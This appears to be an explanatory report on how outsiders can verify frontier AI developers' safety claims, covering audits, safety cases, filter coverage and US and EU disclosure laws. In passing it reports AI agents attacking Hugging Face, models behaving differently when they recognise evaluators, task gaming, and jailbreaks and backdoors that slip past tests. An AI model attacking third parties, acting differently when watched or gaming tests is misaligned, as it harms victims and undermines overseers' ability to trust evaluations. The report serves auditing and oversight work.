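# Verifying AI Developers' Safety Claims, and Whether Auditability Should Be Built In

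## What does it mean to verify a developer's safety claim?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make public claims about how safe those models are. A new model often comes with a system card, a document in which the developer describes the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Developers also make safety claims in company policies and blog posts. Customers, insurers, investors and governments act on these claims. Verifying a claim means finding out whether it is true, using evidence that does not depend on the developer's word.

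Outsiders can seldom verify a developer's safety claims today. Consumers, businesses and governments have to trust what the companies report about their own tests, as Kahn wrote in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). This is partly because a model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and the developers of most leading models keep that file on computers they control. Users can type a request and read the answer, but they cannot see any filters, monitoring software or other models in between.

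The systems also change quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an assessment's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Even with access, few people are equipped to judge what they would see. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, because nobody can audit the work of a role that has no counterpart.

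Inside access to a developer can considerably change what is known about an incident. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that roughly 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas earlier accounts had put the number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

### From verifiable claims to auditing

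By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether any of them followed their own. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements on which evidence and argument can bear. This standard is looser than "formal verification" in computer science, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property. For a verifiable claim, the evidence only has to make the claim more or less likely. How well a claim can be checked depends heavily on its wording. One of the paper's sample claims, that a developer will adhere to the data usage protocols it has specified, is specific enough to check, while another, that it will act in line with society's interests, gives a checker almost nothing to test.

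They made ten recommendations and grouped them by where the evidence comes from. Institutional mechanisms address people and their incentives: outside auditors, red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws), bounties for reporting flaws, and companies sharing information about incidents. Software mechanisms provide evidence about a particular system. An audit trail, for instance, records its development and use so that investigators can retrace what happened. Hardware mechanisms concern computing power and the chips that supply it. They include security features on the chips, precise measurements of how much computing a project used, and public funding for academics' computing, so that they can afford to rerun companies' experiments and check the results.

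Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence already use a method for tying such evidence to a claim, called Claims, Arguments and Evidence. They start with a top-level claim, split it into subclaims, and for each subclaim set out the evidence and the argument that connects the evidence to it. Any claim without a justification counts as an assumption, so readers can at least see which parts are unsupported.

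The 2020 report recommended only that a task force study how to conduct audits and who would pay for them. Miles Brundage, the report's first author, left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded a think tank on auditing, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched publicly in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he traces some of the institute's vision to the 2020 report.

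*Frontier AI Auditing* supplies the definition of auditing used in much of the current debate. An independent third party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies a frontier developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The standards are needed because a developer could otherwise pass by claiming very little. If a company says only that it thought about safety before release, an auditor could confirm this, but the public would learn almost nothing.

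### The terms

From here on, a *safety claim* means any statement by a developer about what its system can do, how it behaves or what safeguards protect it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, in which a frontier safety claim is a published, normative assertion that is liable to inform governance, standards or procurement. Under that definition, "The model is safe enough to release" is a safety claim, while "The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on this test" is only a description. The distinction matters for verification because an outsider with the prompts and scoring rules can recompute the 94%, but rerunning the test won't show why 94% was enough, so the developer has to state its threshold and defend it.

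An *evaluation* is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. *Verification* means checking whether a specific claim is true. The two often go together, but either can happen without the other. Outsiders who have only a developer's report of its own evaluation can't verify anything from it, however careful the evaluation was, and an auditor can verify some claims by reading server logs without testing the model. An *audit* is a broader, independent examination of a system or company that verifies its claims and also judges its practice against a standard.

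*Assurance* is the confidence that a sceptical third party can reasonably place in an audit's conclusion. It depends on what the auditors examined, how they examined it, and how much they had to accept without checking. The 2026 paper grades assurance on four AI Assurance Levels, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

### What an auditor can get access to

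Most of the terms for types of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI and adds "outside-the-box access", meaning access to information about the system that lies outside the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs and sees outputs | Standard test sets; attacks that need only the model's answers |
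| Grey-box | Also sees some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | Has the whole model, weights included, and can train it further | Much stronger automated attacks; study of the model's inner mechanisms; retraining to bring out dormant abilities |
| Documents and staff | Reads code, training data, deployment details and internal test results; interviews employees | Judging the developer's methods; tracing a problem to the decision behind it; designing better tests |

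The last row is separate from white-box access rather than a level above it. An auditor could have all of a model's weights and still not know which customers use it, what filters it runs behind, or what the company's own testers found. Documents alone are also of limited use. Chiodo thinks that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. The 2026 list of things an auditor might ask for therefore includes board minutes, approval emails, system logs and interviews with the staff who run a given process.

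Researchers disagree somewhat about how much black-box access is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence about the system itself rather than a description of it. Casper and colleagues would not deny this, but they stress what black-box access hides. In one of their examples, a model declines a dangerous request, and the tester cannot tell whether a separate filter blocked it or the model's training led it to refuse. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, the same as an ordinary user.

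### Five kinds of claim

What it takes to check a claim depends mostly on what sort of claim it is.

The easiest claim to check is that *a capability is present*. If a developer says its model can find security flaws in software, an outsider with black-box access can test it on that task, and a few clear successes are enough to confirm the claim. The main risk is that the model may have been trained on the test problems, in which case success shows memory rather than skill. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found none that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

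A claim that *a model lacks a capability or a hidden aim* is different, for example the claim that it cannot help a novice build a biological weapon.

A developer may also claim that *a process was followed*, for example that outside experts tested its model before release. The evidence for this is in contracts, dates and people's recollections, and querying the model can't supply it. It also helps to check what the process involved. OpenAI could truthfully claim outside testing of its Astra model, because SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, examined it before release. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports from SecureBio's own disclosure that OpenAI agreed to five business days, that SecureBio got four and cut the scope of its work, and that an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more according to AEF-1, a standard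 that several evaluators have adopted.

To verify a claim that *a safeguard is in place*, an auditor needs to examine the running system. If a developer says a filter screens every request to its deployed model, a tester can send dangerous requests and see some of them blocked, but this doesn't show that the filter blocked them or that it screens every request. The auditor also needs to know whether all traffic passes through the filter (its coverage), how many dangerous requests get past it (its miss rate), and whether any other copy of the model runs without it, perhaps for the company's own staff or a few favoured customers.

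The fourth part of the filter claim, which is also a distinct kind of claim, is that *the model tested is the model served*. An auditor examines one version, while users get whatever the company's servers are running that day. The two may differ for good reasons. Evaluators often ask for a variant with its refusals removed, because a model that declines every question about pathogens reveals little about its capabilities in that area. Someone then has to show how that variant relates to the public one. An auditor can find a mismatch by comparing answers from outside, but proving a match requires the developer's deployment records or an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware or software of exactly what is running.

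### Why absence is hardest to show

Testers can prove that a model has an ability by eliciting it once, but if they fail a thousand times, they may only have asked badly. Casper and colleagues point out that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They add that such tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors (behaviour that appears only on a particular trigger) and other unusual failures. White-box access helps because an auditor can retrain the model and see whether a dormant ability surfaces, but a negative result still doesn't prove that the ability is absent.

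Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) examined what happens when a model recognises its user as a known AI researcher or as someone from certain AI organisations. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, then reported less confidence about their own behaviour, treated potentially harmful requests with less suspicion and reasoned more often. The effects were small on average and do not show a model concealing a dangerous ability, but an auditor whom the model recognises may see slightly different behaviour from what ordinary users see. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but that newer ones no longer do.

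Evidence of absence is still useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. He also warned that test results are hard to extend beyond the settings that produced them. An honest claim of absence therefore has to include who looked, what access they had, how long they looked, and what they would have counted as a find.

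The same problem arises when auditing a whole company. The auditor has to confirm that the developer has disclosed every relevant system and training run, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. In the filter case, an auditor could find a working filter on every deployment the company listed and still know nothing about a deployment missing from the list.

These are also the claims with the most at stake. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion", in which outsiders are least able to reproduce the results that have the greatest consequences. A standard machine-learning result comes with code and a fixed test set, but a statement that red teamers found no worrying help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons comes, on their account, as prose, almost never with the protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold. Theirs is a position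 paper and the ratings are their own broad judgements, but their main example is hard to dismiss. They chose Claude Mythos Preview because they know of no more cooperative disclosure. In April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for the model, and two outside bodies published evaluations. Even so, key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted, and third parties could not reproduce the results behind the safety claims.

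### Why publishing more does not settle it

Developers have good reason not to publish everything. A test that measures how far a model helps with a biological weapon may itself be dangerous to release, and a full description of a filter would help people get round it. Models also hold commercial secrets and personal data. The 2020 report accepts these reasons for secrecy but warns that companies can use them to avoid scrutiny. It proposes letting auditors see, under confidentiality, what the public cannot. Vishwarupe and colleagues add a sensible rule for cases where even that is impossible. The developer may still make its claim, but nobody should accept it as grounds for a release.

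A longer document is still the developer's own account. Every line can be accurate even if the developer left out a test that went badly, and readers would have no way to know.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of verifying companies' claims about the risk that humans lose control of AI, because those claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather see companies and outside investigators produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can, partly so that other scientists can judge the investigators. This is a fair objection to audits that publish only a verdict, since the public then has to trust the auditor instead of the developer. It is a weak objection to using auditors at all, because Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable and that outside scientists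 will have to trust investigators not to lie about what they saw. She is plainly right that the claims are too vague. Nobody can check a statement that a company "manages" a risk until the company has said which systems it means, which safeguards it relies on, and what result would show that those safeguards had failed.

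## What should a statement of a system's safety architecture contain?

A system's safety architecture is the full set of technical and organisational safeguards around it and how they fit together. Outsiders need an account of the whole architecture because the safeguards depend on one another. For instance, training a model to refuse dangerous requests achieves little if a thief can copy the weights and train the refusals away.

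### The layers

Developers should first describe how they train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and any steps they take to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They should also report what the model can do once its refusals are removed, since that determines how much the other safety layers have to prevent. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), University of York safety researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI developers neglect the training layer. They compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout development, rather than because the test planes stayed in the air.

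Filters, monitoring and access rules stand between the user and the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible arrangement for an imaginary developer. One filter reads every request and blocks the harmful ones. Another reads the request and the model's answer together and can block the answer. Both log what they block. If a user keeps sending suspicious requests, the developer suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans them. A person reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to come back. The developer also pays for jailbreaks (inputs that get round the safeguards) and retrains the filters on them every 24 hours.

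In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which working scientists had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned the accounts and used what it learned to update its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This is good evidence that someone at the company acts on suspicious activity, but it doesn't show how many similar users went unnoticed. Developers should therefore also publish figures such as how quickly staff review alerts and how often they miss planted test cases.

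Access rules have to cover people other than customers. The French technology site Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* reports that in April 2026 contractors at a data-labelling firm exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic closed the hole within 90 minutes of hearing about it from outside the company, but it had been open for weeks.

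All of this depends on keeping the model's weights secure. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) treats secure weights as a prerequisite for any argument that relies on controls, because controls work only on computers the developer runs.

Statements about public products also leave out the developer's own use of its models. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a model can cause harm even if no outside customer uses it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the model and describes the review before internal deployment and the monitoring of staff use.

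Finally, readers need to know who can stop a release. According to *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before any recommendation to deploy, and Google DeepMind makes external and high-risk internal deployments only after a governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable. It would also help to know whether anyone can overrule these bodies and whether they have ever said no to a release.

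### Making each claim checkable

For every layer, the developer should give the exact claim, the model version and configuration it applies to, the evidence, the threshold for success, the known failures, who can check the claim and with what access, and what change would void it. For a made-up model, "version 4.1 as served to the public", the entries might look like this:

| Layer | Claim and threshold | Evidence | Failures to disclose | Who can check, with what access | What voids it |
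|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model alone refuses at least 98% of test set A | Results with and without refusal training | Known jailbreaks | An auditor who can query the model without its filters | Any further training |
| Filters | Filters check every request and miss under 1% of test set B | Traffic records; test results | Languages or file types that get through | An auditor with server logs and a test account | A new filter or a new route to the model |
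| Monitoring and response | Staff review every serious alert within 24 hours | Alert records with times | Backlogs; traffic that nobody logs | An auditor with the logs and staff interviews | New alert settings; a jump in traffic |
| Access rules | Nobody gets an exemption from the biology filter without an identity check | List of exemptions; attempts to cheat the check | Vendors with weaker checks | An auditor with account records | A new vendor or type of exemption |
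| Weight security | No employee acting alone can copy the weights | Permission records; a staged theft | Past breaches; attackers nobody simulated | Security specialists on site | A new data centre; changed permissions |
| Internal use | No internal use before a safety review; monitoring covers all use after it | Dated reviews; full list of internal deployments | Tools that the monitoring does not reach | An auditor with internal systems and staff | A new internal model or tool |
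| Release decisions | The safety board can block a release and the chief executive cannot overrule it | Charter; minutes; past decisions | Exceptions made so far | An auditor with minutes and interviews | A change to the charter or membership |

The developer should set the threshold before running the test, since afterwards it is easy to find reasons why the result was good enough.

The statement should list what would void each claim, which is the easiest entry to forget. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers state in advance which changes to a system the existing assessment covers and which require a new one. In its example, the assessment allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a set amount of further training. If the model exceeds those margins, the developer has to do a new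 assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true.

Samadi offers a way to grade documents that developers have published. The reader picks a safety claim and rates its documentation from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories. Safeguards and the risk that remains after them count for 18 points out of 100, and evidence about capabilities counts for 14. The threat model, the decision rule, governance, and monitoring after release count for 12 each, and scope and transparency for 10 each. To get the score, the reader divides each rating by four, multiplies it by the category's weight, and adds the results. Samadi gives little or no credit for work that a developer may have done but does not report, and partial credit for redacted material if the developer explains what it withheld and why.

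Samadi's worked example is a passage in which OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for major deployments. The passage scores 61, with ratings of 3 for scope, the decision rule, governance and transparency, and 2 for everything else. Samadi separately labels confidence in the evidence as "medium", because a well-organised document can rest on tests that nobody outside the company has seen. The score applies to the document rather than the model, so a dangerous model could score well if its developer documented it candidly. Samadi admits that the weights are approximate and that a company could game the scheme by adding the right headings. The scheme is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a way to rank companies.

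### The filter claim in four parts

A developer whose main safeguard against biological misuse is a filter can replace the vague statement "We have strong safeguards" with four claims that somebody can check: every request to the deployed model passes through the filter, the filter misses under 1% of a named test set, the tested model is the one that users get, and no deployment runs without the filter.

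To check coverage, an auditor can compare the number of requests that the model answered over some period with the number that the filter examined and let through. The two should match exactly. The count of answered requests has to come from a source other than the filter's own log, such as billing records, because that log may not include requests that bypassed the filter.

The 1% miss rate needs careful interpretation. If the filter catches all of 300 randomly chosen dangerous requests, an auditor can be 95% confident that it misses under 1% of requests of that kind. If it misses two in 500, the measured rate is 0.4%, but at the same confidence level the true rate could be as high as about 1.25%. The developer should also report how many harmless requests the filter blocks, because a filter can achieve a low miss rate by blocking nearly everything. At a 1% miss rate, someone who makes 100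 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and a clever attacker will do better by learning from each failure, so the miss rate means little unless the developer also explains what happens to an account after repeated blocked requests.

To identify the model, the statement must give version numbers for the model and the filter, along with the settings used during the test. The auditor then compares these with deployment records. Updating the model or the filter invalidates the result until someone repeats the test.

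The claim that every deployment runs with the filter is the one most likely to be false without anyone noticing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes such a case from Anthropic's August report. The company first deployed models with bioweapon filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors talk to the models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even a low-level malicious actor. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no alert reached a reviewer.

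Throughout those eleven months Anthropic could truthfully have said that it had deployed filters against biological misuse, but not that every deployment ran with them. When the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old conversations, the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff, 378 from deliberate attack exercises, and 62 from neither. People then read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises, and Clubic reports that they found no clearly worrying misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is fairly reassuring about what happened, although people read only conversations the model had flagged. But Anthropic now thinks it more likely that its safeguards have similar problems it does not know about, and it raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low but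 not negligible".

### From separate claims to a safety case

Even if all four parts of the filter claim are true, the risk could still be too high. The test set might leave out the requests that matter most, or a 1% miss rate might be enough for a patient attacker to succeed. Somebody therefore has to argue from the facts about the filter to a conclusion about harm. Engineers call a document that does this a safety case. It gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and it later spread to railways, oil platforms, defence and self-driving cars.

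Clymer and colleagues described in detail how to apply safety cases to advanced AI in 2024, and Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, worked out how companies and regulators might use them. A safety case starts with a *claim* about outcomes. Buhl and colleagues give the example that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. "We tested the model with the best methods" is not enough, because it describes a process. The developer also states the conditions under which the claim holds, and the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

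The *argument* comes next. It splits the claim into subclaims, as in the Claims, Arguments and Evidence method. Clymer and colleagues do this in six steps. The developer first defines the whole system and where it will run, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that the weights are secure. The developer then divides the system into parts, assesses the risk from each part alone, and finally assesses the risk from the parts interacting. The last step is needed because two parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

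"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sorts arguments that a system is safe into four types. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm even without restrictions. A control argument is that the model could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even if it could misbehave. A deference argument relies on the judgment of another AI system that has earned trust. Inability arguments are the best understood, but they stop working once a model becomes capable enough, so a developer that needs a filter for dangerous biological content is in effect making a control argument.

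The *evidence* consists of the test results, logs, expert judgement and records of decisions that support the smallest claims. Reviewers have to check both that it is sound and that it is the right kind. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls a claim "fragile" if no independent party can repeat the check, or if the evidence is of a kind that could not support the conclusion, though the claim may well be true. By this standard, the claim about the filter's miss rate is not fragile as long as an auditor can rerun the test set, but a claim that the model has no hidden aims is fragile if it rests on observing the model's behaviour.

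The statement should then list the *objections*, which safety engineers call defeaters. These are facts that would break the link between the evidence and the claim. The misuse case by Clymer and colleagues includes most of them as claims that the developer must defend. Its top claim is that an AI assistant does not raise a certain risk above a set limit, and it considers only novice attackers with under $30,000. To measure the safeguards, a red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many it gets over time. A separate team tests how long it takes a banned user to open a new account, and the developer adds that time to the total.

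The developer then estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of work, and how much work novices are willing to put in. Combining these estimates gives the expected harm. The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with the assistant and its safeguards, and the difference is the added risk. This approach accounts for patient attackers much better than a miss rate does, because it measures how much effort an attack takes. But it depends heavily on expert guesses about how persistent would-be terrorists are, and nobody can test those guesses directly.

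The defeaters follow from the method. The red team may be less skilled or less motivated than real attackers. The harmful requests may not resemble those attackers would send, or the model may behave differently during the test. The tested safeguards may be stronger than those in use. The developer may also fail to keep the safeguards running, which the case addresses with a separate claim that they "will be kept in place" for as long as the model is deployed. Anthropic's contractor traffic would have defeated that claim, no matter how well the filter had scored in testing.

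### What developers have published

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how the company would make safety cases about misuse. It covers inability cases, which rest on tests of dangerous capabilities, and control cases, which rest on safeguards. The paper is a plan for such arguments, not a finished case for a particular model.

Anthropic has gone further with its risk reports, beginning with its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025). In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy to require such reports across all its deployed models. The policy requires Anthropic to explain how its models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards against that harm fit together, and then to judge the overall risk.

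The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and covers three dangers: models acting against their developers' intentions, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its treatment of misaligned models comes close to a full safety case. Anthropic argues for eight numbered claims, several with subclaims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could occur. A section on limitations lists possible defeaters, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The company also acknowledged weak evidence, saying it was less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

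*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a reader's guide to the report, notes that the weapons argument is less formal. That is unfortunate, because the contractor traffic appears in the weapons section, and a numbered claim that every deployment has a filter would have given someone a reason to check. Anthropic also states its verdicts in words, whereas the example from Buhl and colleagues uses a number. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and it is hard to say what evidence would have changed that rating to "low".

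### Does the detail help attackers?

Publishing two of the four parts of the filter claim would help attackers. They could use the list of deployments that have no filter to choose where to attack, and the test set to see which requests the filter's makers thought of. But they would gain almost nothing from learning that the filter missed 0.4% of a test set, or that the tested version is the one in service. The developer can publish the miss rate and the version match, and show the test questions and the list of exceptions only to reviewers.

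Buhl and colleagues suggest sharing redacted safety cases with the public, and Brundage and colleagues would have auditors give a full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and a shorter one to everyone else. This arrangement is weak because the developer chooses what to cut. Anthropic redacts text that would raise the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text when it sees too little public benefit in publishing it. Commercial sensitivity is much easier to interpret broadly. As a sensible check, Anthropic gave the unredacted text of its pilot report to METR and to an internal stress-testing team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Samadi suggests that a redacted passage should still identify the kind of claim and evidence, whether the model crossed a threshold, who made the decision and why the developer cut the details.

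### Can a safety case become advocacy?

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, and they may write it after the decision is mostly made. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". One example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force Nimrod that was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the loss proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that reviewers would concentrate on what could fail. Feakins and colleagues think AI is heading for the same problem, because most AI safety cases justify a deployment after the developer has finished the model. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners believe they do.

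Starting the safety argument earlier would help. Buhl and colleagues want developers to sketch it while they are still planning a training run, when a gap in it can still change the design. Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an outside team should write a risk case against the system, and that the regulator should read both cases. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. That is a reason to doubt risk cases as a substitute, but a weaker reason to doubt using the two together. A safety case is one-sided, and an outside team with the time and money to argue against it seems a good remedy.

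METR's independent *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence in the February report, but found that the argument overlooked the danger that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before automating all of it. For the August report, Anthropic had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section, with access to internal messages and code. Clubic reports that in 24 minutes the model judged the section honest and broadly accurate, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts allowed. A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, though it can read far more internal material than an outsider has time for.

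Reviewers of a document can find a bad argument or a missing danger, but they are much less likely to find a false statement that its authors believe. For example, when Anthropic published its February report, it did not yet know that the filters had been off for contractors since the previous May.

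## What must developers disclose, and what do they disclose in practice?

Until 2025, developers decided almost entirely for themselves what to publish about a model. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since set minimum contents for disclosures, though some of their rules do not apply yet. The American states require short summaries that anyone can read, while the EU requires developers to send a much fuller report to a regulator.

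### From model cards to risk reports

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining who collected it, how, and why. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with datasheets listing their operating limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues extended the idea to trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their model card is a page or two long and gives the model's version, its intended uses, and its test results broken down by group, so a reader can see whether a face-analysis model makes more mistakes with women than with men.

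A model card covers only the model, and by 2023 companies were selling models with filters and usage rules. That year OpenAI published a system card of about 60 pages with GPT-4, describing what red teamers had found and what the company had done about it. Other leading developers adopted similar formats, and some system cards now run well past 100 pages. Anthropic's risk reports differ from both kinds of card because the company uses them to argue for a verdict on the risk from all its models together.

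The documents have grown, but developers still choose most of what goes into them. Two system cards may report different tests, or the same test with different settings, and then a reader can't compare the results.

### Reporting a single test

In *STREAM* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues tried to fix this for individual tests by proposing a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A developer that follows the standard explains which threat the test is relevant to, who wrote and graded the questions, and how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's best performance. It also gives human scores for comparison and says what result would have changed its conclusion.

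The same approach would improve the miss-rate part of the filter claim. "The filter missed under 1%" leaves out who wrote the dangerous requests, whether the testers used jailbreaks, and whether the developer would have delayed the release at 2%. But even a perfect test report can't establish the filter's coverage or rule out unfiltered deployments.

Official standards bodies are also working on documentation. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began writing "zero drafts", early texts that it passes to private standards organisations to finish. Documentation of models and datasets was one of the first topics. In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide to running automated tests on language models and reporting the results. The international bodies ISO and IEC have a standard for how organisations manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), and a common scheme for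 describing what a developer might disclose, ISO/IEC 12792 (2025). A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers its management processes and gives little evidence of whether a particular filter works.

These standards could gain some legal weight in the United States because the California, New York and Illinois texts all require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards.

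### What the American states require

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. It does not cover capable models trained with less computing power.

Whenever a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model of this kind, it must publish a transparency report. Every report must include the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions, little of which concerns safety. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frontier AI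 framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A system card satisfies the requirement if it contains all this information.

Large developers must publish the framework too. It has to cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The law only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company could comply with a threshold worded so loosely that no result would clearly cross it.

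New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The two laws require almost word for word the same contents in a transparency report. New York's law also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. This gives officials a better argument against a vague framework, but the law does not define how much detail is enough.

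Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same list and adds a yearly independent audit. The framework and audit duties start in January 2028. The bill also calls for the summaries to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help researchers collect hundreds of reports and notice when a company quietly changes its wording or stops reporting a test. It would help much more if the bill also set the fields. As written, a developer could put a few vague paragraphs in a machine-readable file, leaving software no separate fields to compare.

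All three texts also define "deploy" to exclude giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The contractors whose conversations with Anthropic's models went unfiltered for eleven months were there to give feedback on the models, so their access probably would not have triggered a transparency report. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Those summaries might cover such access, but they are exempt from public records requests.

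### What the EU requires

Providers of general-purpose models that reached the market on or after 2 August 2025 have had duties under the EU AI Act since that date. The European Commission's AI Office could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Lawmakers have postponed many of the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

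Under *Article 53* of the Act, providers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, including the test results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The public gets a summary of the training content, as the Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", the European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) also requires documentation of the evaluation criteria and metrics, the method for finding limitations, and any adversarial testing.

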